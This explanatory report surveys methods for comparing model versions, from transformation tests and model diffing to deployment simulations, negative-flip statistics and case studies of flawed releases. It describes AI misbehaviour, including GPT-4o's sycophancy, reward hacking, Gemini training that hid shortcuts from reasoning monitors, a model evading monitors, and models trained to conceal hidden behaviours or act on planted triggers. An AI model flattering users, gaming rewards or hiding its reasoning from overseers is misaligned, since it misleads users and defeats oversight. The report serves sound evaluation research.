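| Task | Original answers that were wrong | Wrong original answers that raised an alarm | Alarms in which the original answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one statement follows from another | 29% | 21% | 32% |
| Answering questions about a text | 24% | 13% | 25% |
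| Judging sentiment | 18% | 28% | 19% |
| Naming the relation between two things | 87% | 34% | 88% |

The last row exaggerates the models' errors, because the dataset accepts only one relation where several may be right. In every row, though, most wrong answers passed the test, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the altered input.

The last column bears on Cho and colleagues' suggestion to use alarms to select inputs for people to label. In each task, the original answer was wrong about as often among the alarms as among all the tests, so a reviewer who looked only at the original answers would do little better than with a random sample. To benefit from the alarm, the reviewer also has to read the answer to the altered input, which is often where the fault is.

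### Running transformation tests on successive versions

A team can run the same transformation tests on the baseline and the candidate. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) present a tool that does this for text classifiers. They started with one classifier, retrained it, trained a smaller model to imitate the retrained one, and then quantized the smaller model. This gave them four versions and three updates to test. They used ten transformations, such as adding spaces, changing capitalization and inserting typos.

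For each transformation, Alteron uses only examples whose original text both versions classify correctly. It measures how often each version still behaves as expected after the transformation, and raises an alarm if the candidate's pass rate is too far below the baseline's. In 81 comparisons, it raised 16 alarms, 11 of them serious enough under its rules to block a release.

In one of these cases, retraining raised accuracy at judging whether one statement follows from another from 46.5% to 72.6%. But it also lowered the pass rate on tests where the tool added spaces to the text, from 69.1% to 44.7%. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown that the candidate was worse at coping with untidy text.

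Hossain and colleagues do not report checking by hand how many of the 16 alarms were real. Automatic rules screened the altered texts, and adding spaces should rarely change a text's meaning, so the large fall in that example is probably a real loss. When a transformation alters the wording, it is harder to tell whether an alarm is real without reading some of the cases.

Alteron also discards much of what transformation tests can reveal about faults shared by both versions. It excludes every example that either version gets wrong in its original form. In the retraining case, that was more than half of the examples, because the baseline was 46.5% accurate. Alteron raises an alarm only when the pass rate falls. The baseline in that case failed 30.9% of the tests, so a candidate that failed the same 30.9% would have raised no alarm. A team could catch these shared failures by also setting a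 minimum pass rate for every version.

### When the test changes and the model stays the same

A difference between two test runs may come from the *test harness*, the code that prepares the inputs, runs the model and scores its outputs. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns from video how scenes develop. Each of the paper's 506 tests pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one, such as a video of a solid object passing through a barrier. The model passes if its scores mark the possible video as more plausible.

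The researchers ran every test with four settings for how much of the video the model used at once. They labelled each test with the number of settings under which the model was right, from four (a consistent pass) to zero (a consistent failure). They then changed the harness twice without changing the model.

The first change fixed a bug that had mixed meaningless zeros into the scores. Accuracy, based on the majority result across the four settings, rose from 48.3% to 48.5%. Of the 11 test labels that changed, six improved and five got worse, including three that went from a consistent pass to a consistent failure. The earlier passes had depended on the bug, so these five apparent regressions came from fixing it.

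The second change deliberately altered how the harness calculated scores. It changed 214 labels, 100 for the better and 114 for the worse. The number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% because more tests ended in a two-to-two tie, and accuracy excludes ties.

Across the two changes, 119 tests got worse, but the model had not regressed, because its weights had stayed the same. Huo and colleagues describe such a change as "a signal to inspect, not proof of a fault". The model also did no better than chance on these two-way choices, so many of its passes may have been luck, and small changes in scoring could reverse them. A team comparing two models should run both through the same version of the harness, or it may blame the candidate for a change in the test.

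### Where models differ from compilers

Zhou (2026) observes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that traditional software testing relies on predictable behaviour and well-defined oracles, and that machine learning provides neither. A compiled program that follows the C standard should normally print the same values every time, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently on each run. DiffTestGen can discard tests with unstable results, but discarding every prompt with variable answers could exclude most of a chatbot's work from testing.

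A model update can also involve many more changes than a code update. The pull requests from the Testora experiments altered an average of 11.8 lines of code, so DiffTestGen could focus on those lines. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, and a team can't tell from a list of changed weights which questions the candidate will answer differently. If a supplier updates the model behind a product, the product's own code may not have changed.

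Many of the resulting differences are harmless. DIGITAL's engineers could filter out many of them automatically, because the C standard defines which programs have a fixed result. A team can write similar rules for narrow tasks, for instance by treating "3 May" and "May 3" as the same date, but not for open-ended text such as advice.

Even when a difference matters, there may be no specification that determines which version is right. Engineers can check a disputed compiler result against the C standard, and Hu and colleagues could compare a changed output with the developer's stated purpose. But the stated purpose of a model update is often only to make the model more helpful or accurate, which does not determine the right answer to a particular question.

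McKeeman suggests that a majority vote among competing compilers could serve as a provisional standard, which the developers of the outvoted compiler could try to prove wrong. Two versions of a model cannot form a majority when they disagree. Adding older versions would break the tie, but if the candidate version has corrected an error passed down through all the earlier versions, they would outvote the only right answer.

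## Comparing checkpoints of language models

When two versions of a chatbot differ on almost every input, reviewers can read a sample of output pairs, but some changes are hard to see one pair at a time. A table in a single answer would not seem wrong, and a reviewer would have to read hundreds of answers and count the tables to notice that they had become 20 times as common.

*Model diffing* means finding and describing systematic differences between two models. Researchers use it on released versions and on *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. It produces a list of perhaps a few dozen statements, such as "the candidate uses more tables". People review these statements instead of thousands of output pairs, and decide whether each change is real, how often it occurs and whether it is an improvement.

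Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares model diffing to the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. With such a tool, a programmer approving an update to a million-line program reads only the 50 new lines. The comparison is too generous because a code tool lists every changed line, whereas model diffing lists only the differences that a particular method finds.

### From 1,000 prompts to a list of differences

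Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built a pipeline that needs only the two models' outputs.

1. Run both models on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Show a language model each prompt with its two responses, and ask it to list the differences.
3. Replace the models' names in these descriptions with a neutral placeholder, then turn the descriptions into embeddings and cluster them.
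4. Ask the language model to sum up each cluster in one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
5. Attribute the behaviour to the model that showed it in most of the cluster's descriptions. Drop the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.
6. Have a judging model check each hypothesis, first on the original responses and then on responses to 500 new prompts.

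DiffUse also clusters differences, but it sends reviewers one example from each cluster, whereas this pipeline sends them a sentence about the whole cluster.

The neutral placeholder puts "the baseline is wordier" and "the candidate is wordier" in the same cluster, which makes the 65% rule risky. If a candidate starts refusing medical questions and stops refusing legal ones, the descriptions may form a single cluster about refusals. That cluster would be split about evenly between the models, so the pipeline would drop it.

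In the final check, the judge sees a hypothesis and two responses, but not which model the hypothesis names. It picks the response that shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither. Kempf and colleagues calculate two figures from its answers:

frequency = prompts on which the judge picks a response ÷ all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which it picks the predicted model's response ÷ prompts on which it picks a response

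The researchers applied the pipeline to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a later preview. One hypothesis was that the preview used more tables. The judge picked a response on 57 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 11.4%) and chose the preview's on 55 of those (an accuracy of 96.5%). They then searched the responses for table markup and found it in 0.7% of the stable version's and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations in mathematical notation also rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had documented neither change.

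Most of the differences between the Gemini versions were less clear. The hypotheses averaged 63.4% accuracy, compared with around 50% for a hypothesis with no information about either model.

Kempf and colleagues also tested the pipeline on a small Qwen model given extra training on risky financial advice. One finding was that this model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. That finding had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Another finding, that the model's answers had become shorter, had a frequency of 82.6%. A team that read the findings in order of frequency would reach the harmful advice late, although it matters far more than the shorter answers.

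Earlier work had combined the two figures into a single score:

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This measure gives 0.1 to a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always comes from the predicted model. It gives the same score to one that appears on every prompt but comes from the predicted model only 55% of the time. Reviewers would want to know about the first and could probably ignore the second, so Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately.

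The frequency of a behaviour also depends on how broadly the hypothesis describes it. The researchers compared their pipeline with a method based on *features*, patterns in a model's internal activity that tend to accompany something recognisable in the text. A third model processes all the responses, and the method identifies features that are more active on one model's text than on the other's. For the Qwen model, this method produced a broader hypothesis about counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, and the frequency rose to 17.2%. For Gemini, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which the preview uses to draw tables. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but a reviewer can act more easily on "uses tables" than on a count of hyphens.

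### Checking a list for chance findings

A language model asked to name differences between two models will nearly always name some, even if they are accidents of a few responses. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) therefore test each description statistically. They group prompts by topic, show a language model about 20 pairs of responses from one group, and ask it to describe how the two models differ. Another language model then reads the description and one new response at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and scores which of the two models, as described, the response fits better. The description passes if these scores separate the two models better than chance would. A correction for running many tests aims to keep false descriptions to about 5% of those that pass.

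The researchers used this on three changes to Llama models: training a model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, editing ten facts directly into a model's weights, and making a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many statements passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Prompts about values and personality (135 statements) | Sentences to complete (50 statements) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 statements) |
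|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The zero in the last row is reassuring, since the method could easily have reported 135 differences that weren't real. But the result also depends heavily on the prompts. When given sentences to complete, the model trained to forget Harry Potter more often left blanks or got facts wrong about unrelated subjects. A team that had used only the personality prompts would have concluded that the change had no side effects.

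Editing ten facts in the model also had side effects that its developers would not want. Its output kept drifting towards Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned those places. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the personality prompts showed almost no change.

Pope and colleagues warn that a statement can pass even if part of it is false. It may describe a change in tone and a change in content, and pass because the tone alone is enough to tell the models apart. Reviewers still need to check each claim against examples.

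### Agents that write their own prompts

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a way to search for differences between models beyond a fixed set of prompts. An *agent*, here a language model that decides its own next step, sends prompts to two models and gets up to five answers from each. It studies the answers, forms a hypothesis and writes new prompts to test it. Its instructions are to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, to look for prompts where its hypothesis fails, and to state what differs and when. After at most ten turns, it reports a difference or says it found none.

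For each pair of models, the researchers ran the agent 50 times, each time with a different opening prompt. These ranged from a request for a haiku to a question about how to hot-wire a car. Another language model then picked the three most interesting findings.

The agents compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that the newer model could write to an exact word count, which the older one often failed to do. But the newer model's stories about a "brave" member of some profession always had a male hero, often called Elias Thorne, while the older model varied both the sex and the name. As with the extra tables, a reviewer reading one pair of responses at a time could easily miss this regression. In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro gave them only when the user mentioned self-harm.

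The researchers say their findings held up in their own spot checks. Like other results from generated inputs, the reports do not show how often users would see these differences. A team can find out by counting how often an agent's hypothesis holds in the pool, as Kempf and colleagues did with tables.

To measure false alarms, the researchers had agents compare a model with itself. They describe the false-alarm rate as generally low and expect it to fall further if one agent proposes a difference and another tests it. Some false alarms are hard to avoid because the agents' instructions set a 5% significance level, so 50 runs would produce two or three false reports even if each agent tested only one pattern.

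### Finding what changed and when it changes

The researchers also planted behaviours so that they would know the right answer. They gave one copy of a model an extra instruction, such as to reply in French, but only when the prompt met a condition called the *trigger*. All 50 opening prompts met some triggers, such as having fewer than 30 words. Other triggers were rare, with four opening prompts mentioning an animal and none containing a spelling mistake. A report earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half a point for identifying the trigger, or a quarter point for either if its description was too narrow.

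Agents often solved these puzzles at least in part. In one, the model replied in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words, and an agent earned full marks for placing the switch at about 175 to 180 characters. In another, the model used British spelling only after a prompt with spelling mistakes, and an agent scored nothing after reporting an unrelated difference in how the two copies answered "Are you Gemini?" Overall, the agents were much better at identifying the changed behaviour than its trigger, though Google DeepMind notes that this may reflect the particular behaviours and triggers in the test.

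The trigger matters because it determines which users see the change. In one test, the altered copy changed its Python indentation only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent found the change but reported it as general behavior, so a team that trusted the report would have greatly overestimated how often it occurs.

Reviewing only disagreements makes triggers harder to find. The agent also had to see long prompts, which both copies answered in English, to learn that the French replies depended on prompt length. Someone who sees only the prompts with French replies cannot tell whether anything distinguishes them from the others. A team investigating a described difference should therefore also look at some similar inputs on which the versions agree.

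For comparison, the researchers gave nearly the same instructions to an agent that could query only the altered copy. They used subtler changes for this test, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or two-space indentation instead of four. Agents that could query both models almost always did better. Two-space indentation is not strange in itself, so an agent has little reason to report it unless it knows how the model behaved before.

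But agents that saw only one model sometimes noticed other behaviors. In the indentation test, one such agent reported that the model named nearly every fictional dog and cat Barnaby. The agent scored zero because this was not the planted change. However, the planted change affected only Python code, so the original model presumably has the same habit, in which case the agent had found a fault that both models share.

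### A trained assumption that both studies missed

Kempf et al. and Google DeepMind each tested their method on a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is female. When asked what to wear to a wedding, this model answers as if the user were a woman. Neither method detected the assumption.

Both found other differences, which were real. Kempf and colleagues report that the trained model gave shorter answers (97.3% accuracy, 83.0% frequency) and that it repeated itself and made up facts more often. Google DeepMind's agents also noticed the short answers, and reported that the trained model no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations and gave code without formatting or explanation.

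According to Kempf and colleagues, the pipeline missed the difference in gender assumptions because of the prompts. They had a language model rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to reveal an assumption about gender, and only 57 scored at least four out of five. They then collected 200 answers to each of these 57 from both the original and the trained model. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. A larger search, which found 513 suitable prompts among nearly 20,000, gave the same result. The pipeline could not have found a difference barely present in the outputs. The automatic judges were also unreliable on this question. One judge classified the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral advice in another.

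This does not fully explain the second failure, because the agents could write any prompt they liked. One of their opening prompts asked the model to mock the user's outfit, which is similar to the wedding question. Google DeepMind's researchers blame the test model instead. They suspect that such training damages models slightly in many ways, and that some of the damage is easier to notice than the intended behaviour. A reader points out in a comment under the post that the training examples were all short and plain, which would explain the short answers. The reader suggests instructing the model to assume the user is female, then training it on the answers it gives, so that little else changes.

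That would make a fairer test, but a real update can also change many things at once. Each of Google DeepMind's agents stops after confirming one difference, so 50 agents may report the same few obvious changes and miss a subtle one. A team could give later agents a list of what earlier ones had found and tell them to look for something else, though neither study tried this.

### Comparing internals

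Two versions of a language model may compute the same answer differently, and researchers with access to the models can compare more than their text. At each step, a language model gives every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a score called a *logit*. If a word's probability was tiny to begin with, training might make it 100 times as probable without the word ever appearing in a sample of outputs.

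Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such words. They run a model and its fine-tuned version on 1,000 ordinary texts and calculate, for each token,

change = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original model

At each of the first 30 positions in a text, the method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. Reviewers get a list of the tokens recorded most often.

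The researchers tested this on a Llama model with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had trained it to believe false claims about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal those beliefs. The list contained words related to at least a third of the biases. For example, it included "chocolate" because the model believed that reward models favour chocolate in recipes, even where it is unsuitable. Colour words appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual texts, which fits a bias about answers in Spanish. The choice of text therefore still matters, but less than it does for outputs, because words related to the biases appeared even though most of the texts had nothing to do with them.

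Someone still has to work out the model's behaviour from a list of words, such as what the model does with chocolate. Kempf and colleagues tried a similar comparison on the Gemini versions, using the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and found mostly formatting differences, such as one dollar sign around an equation instead of two.

Other methods compare *activations*, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between two models' activations over ordinary text and translates the result into related words. It works well after narrow training, but Kocher and colleagues found that it did worse than their own method, and earlier work had shown that it works less well when developers mix unrelated data into the training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another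 model's activations. It identified risky financial advice in one model's training from the difference in activations on a harmless prompt. It also identified the hidden behaviour of Gemma models trained to assume the user's gender, the kind of assumption that the two output-based studies missed. But a team has to ask it a question, and may not think to ask about gender.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two further methods on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that they were trained not to admit. The first method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each layer's weights. It did much better than earlier methods on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those that had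 learned it from conversation transcripts. The second method amplifies differences between two models' logits during writing, so that suppressed words appear in the output. It performed about as well as the first, and it worked even without the original model if the researchers compared the suspect model with one given a safety prompt. An auditor rarely knows how a model learned a hidden behaviour, so the poor result on transcripts is a serious weakness of the weight method.

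Comparing internals can also produce more leads than people have time to check. Anthropic reports that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features that only one model has, and that few of them may matter. Its researchers test a promising feature by suppressing or amplifying it while the model runs. When they suppressed one in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that training can also change how a model represents an old concept, and that current methods may mistake the changed representation for a new concept.

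### Comparisons in system cards

Developers have begun to publish comparisons of successive versions in *system cards*, the reports on safety testing that accompany a release. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each and had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write another. An automatic grader then labelled replies that broke OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 write new last replies, so that both versions went through the same process.

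The overall rate of violations was about the same. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. A human review of ordinary size could not detect such changes, since 10,000 replies from each version would contain about five cases of forbidden sexual content for one and seven for the other. OpenAI tested each category at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one category in ten would seem to have changed even if none had.

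OpenAI calls this method *deployment simulation*. It grades every reply, whether or not the versions differ, so it also counts violations that both versions commit, provided the grader recognises them.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked such forecasts against what happened after earlier releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases in which the rate of a violation changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Predicting the size of a change was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, although it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first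 appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, where models use tools whose state is hard to recreate.

Outsiders can try the same test with WildChat, a public set of conversations. When the researchers used it instead of OpenAI's private records, their forecasts were less accurate but still useful.

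OpenAI simulated work as well as conversation for its next major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers tell it to. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better aligned, so much of the drop in flags probably reflects a real improvement. If the flags depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, though, some of the drop may come from faults that have become harder to detect.

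## What updates of released models have shown

Early studies of model updates looked for a fair way to measure negative flips, which are right answers that an update turns wrong. For image classifiers, *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divided the number of negative flips by the number of test images to get a *negative flip rate*. An accurate new model always has a low rate because it makes few errors. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also divided the number of negative flips by the new model's total errors, to get the share of those errors that users would have avoided by keeping the old model.

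For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of up to more than 60%, with more negative flips in updates that brought smaller gains. On one multiple-choice test, an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points and had a rate of 10.3%. On another, Microsoft's Phi 2 was 8.3 points more accurate than Phi 1.5, and the rate was 3.1%. Part of this pattern is arithmetic:

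losses = (questions that exactly one version gets right − net gain in right answers) ÷ 2

For the same amount of change, a smaller gain means more losses. Flip rates were also high for dialogue summaries, where even a small drop in an automatic score counts as a flip.

Sheng and Lu measured five updates between models with seven to nine billion parameters, released between December 2023 and April 2025. They report negative flips as a share of the answers the old version got right. The table shows some of their results.

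| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GPQA (difficult multiple choice) | +4.5 | 61 of 147 (41.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
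| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

The first row covers 3,000 questions, which is enough to work out all four outcomes.

| | Qwen3 right | Qwen3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 right** | 880 | 365 |
| **Qwen2.5 wrong** | 428 | 1,327 |

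Qwen3 correctly answered 428 questions that Qwen2.5 got wrong, but missed 365 that Qwen2.5 got right, for a net gain of 2.1 points. A team would need to review about 1,700 questions that exactly one version got right to have a 95% chance of confirming a lead this small. The 365 losses make up only 22% of Qwen3's errors. Qwen2.5 also got the other 1,327 questions wrong, and people reviewing only disagreements would see only those on which the two versions chose different wrong options.

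Some of these flips may be due to chance. GPQA has four options per question, and Qwen2.5 got 33% right, where guessing would give 25%. If it could reliably answer 47 of the 448 questions and guessed the rest, about 100 of its 147 correct answers were lucky, and guessing again would make about 75 of those wrong. Only 61 became wrong, so chance could account for every flip. Chance is a less likely explanation for GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number. These are also small models by the standards of late 2026, and none used a separate reasoning phase, so the rates may not apply to the leading models.

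Sheng and Lu also tested ways to find flips without an answer key. They ranked all the MMLU-Pro questions by different signals and calculated how often a randomly chosen flip ranked above a randomly chosen question that had not flipped. Chance would give 50%. Ranking by the new version's lack of confidence gave 59% to 63%, depending on the update, and ranking by how far the update had shifted the probabilities of the answer options gave 67% to 77%. At least on this test, comparing versions is therefore a better guide to losses than the new version's confidence alone. But large shifts also produce wins, so someone still has to judge which answer is right.

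In another experiment, the 10% of questions with the highest predicted risk went automatically to the old version. For the Llama update, on a set of short programming problems, this repaired 31% of the negative flips, the problems that only the old version had solved. Accuracy didn't change, because the old version failed an equal number of problems that the new one had solved.

Those tests have answer keys, but when a company updates a chatbot, people usually have to judge whether a difference is good or bad. Much of the public evidence on how well they judge comes from companies' accounts of their own mistakes. These accounts can show in detail how a particular fault got past review, but there are few of them, companies choose which to publish, and they leave out faults that nobody noticed. Candidates that reviewers rightly stopped also tend not to become public. Two cases from OpenAI and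 one from Google therefore show some ways a comparison can mislead, but not how often it does.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

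The two versions clearly differed, and reviewers noticed the difference. The candidate generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts and in a small A/B test, in which some users got the candidate while others kept the baseline. Experts who had spent time talking to the candidate were less happy with it, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, though. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

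The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had introduced a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test included the same kind of rating among its measures. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, which then looks like an improvement in a test that uses their ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, also says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A person who rates a single answer may enjoy being agreed with but cannot know what effect months of agreement would have.

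Bias of this kind is much more harmful than random mistakes. If a candidate truly wins 200 disagreements and loses 100, and reviewers get one verdict in five wrong at random, they will record about 180 wins and 120 losses. The candidate is still ahead, though by less, and the team can make up for the noise with about 2.8 times as many reviews.

Now suppose that the candidate truly wins only 100 and loses 200. Reviewers recognise every win, but in 60% of the losses they prefer the candidate's answer because it flatters them. They will record 220 wins and 80 losses. In general,

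recorded share of wins = w × a + (1 − w) × b

where w is the true share of wins, a is the chance that reviewers recognise a win, and b is the chance that they mistake a loss for one. In this example, w is one third, a is 1 and b is 0.6, so the recorded share is 73%. Extra reviews would only make the team more certain of the wrong conclusion. The statistics of disagreement review, including the tests that a team can stop at any time, all take the verdicts as given.

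To estimate a and b, a team can have specialists judge some of the same disagreements again, using a written standard. OpenAI already had such a standard in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. If OpenAI had asked testers whether an answer agreed with the user more than the facts justified, it would probably have had a count to weigh against the A/B test. Model diffing might have helped by turning a vague unease into a statement such as "the candidate agrees with users more often", though someone would still have had to recognise this as a fault.

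OpenAI's way of building updates may also have hidden the problem. The company tests many small changes separately and then combines the promising ones. Each change in this update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Comparing the baseline with each change separately could have missed a fault that appeared only when the changes were combined.

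OpenAI does not say how many of its experts objected, or how often they object to updates that turn out well, so it is hard to know how much weight it should have given their unease at the time. The company has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

### Goblins from one personality

ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins were a much milder fault, and people noticed them first. Users had complained that the model addressed them with odd familiarity. While OpenAI was checking the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

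OpenAI had therefore measured the difference but misjudged its importance. Like the extra tables in Gemini's answers, the goblins were a fault only because of how often they appeared. A reviewer comparing two answers might even have preferred the one with the goblin, which OpenAI concedes can be charming.

A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and a second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could then choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which made these mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. A random sample of 1,000 responses would include only about 25 from Nerdy, so a team comparing versions would do better to sample each personality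 separately.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from the same training task, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with goblins or gremlins. A comparison of finished versions could have detected the creature words but not explained them.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain an unusual word, and the model begins to use that word more. Developers then use the model's answers as examples for further training, which makes the word even more likely. When OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, it found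 many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

Comparing neighbouring versions could have greatly understated the habit. Suppose the word appeared 100 times in a fixed number of responses before GPT-5.1, and 275 times after it. If it appeared 330 times in the next version, comparing the last two would show a rise of 20%, although the word had become more than three times as common as it was originally. If it still appeared 275 times, the comparison would show no change.

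Changes to the product can make the comparison even more misleading. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never had it. Suppose a product uses the word "goblin" 300 times, 200 of them in Nerdy responses. If Nerdy is removed and the next model uses the word twice as often in the remaining responses, the total falls by a third, to 200, even though the rate outside Nerdy has doubled. GPT-5.5 did use the words more than GPT-5.4, even without the personality.

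OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Employees noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they tried that model in Codex. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. The instruction does not remove the tendency from the model, so anyone comparing GPT-5.5 with a later version should give both the same instructions, preferably without that one.

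### Reasoning that hid more shortcuts

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers can read it for signs of cheating, such as *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. For instance, a program might check for the test examples and return the expected results without solving the general problem.

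*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training mistake at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. By the end of the run, terms related to hacking had become 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions had risen by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

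If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the figures would be roughly as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

A reviewer who counted suspicious words in the model's written reasoning would have reported a fall of 61% between the checkpoints. A more careful reviewer, who identified every shortcut the model admitted to, would still have reported a fall of about 10%. Either could easily have seen that the checkpoints differed, but the written reasoning made the later one look better even though unmentioned shortcuts had become about four times as common.

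The penalty is the most likely cause. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a released model, but they do show that a drop in admissions doesn't necessarily mean a drop in cheating. Google could tell the difference because it also examined the solutions. A team comparing versions of a coding agent should likewise judge what each version did, for example by running its programs on tests that the agent has not seen.

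Reasoning can become misleading even without a penalty on what it says. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models on tasks that they could cheat at. Some runs included a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from drifting too far from the probabilities its original version gives to each word. The models in those runs learned to cheat while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem, probably because the original model would have written honest problem-solving, so imitating it incurred little penalty. If so, training kept the candidate's words close to the baseline's while its behaviour moved away, and comparing their reasoning would have revealed little to review.

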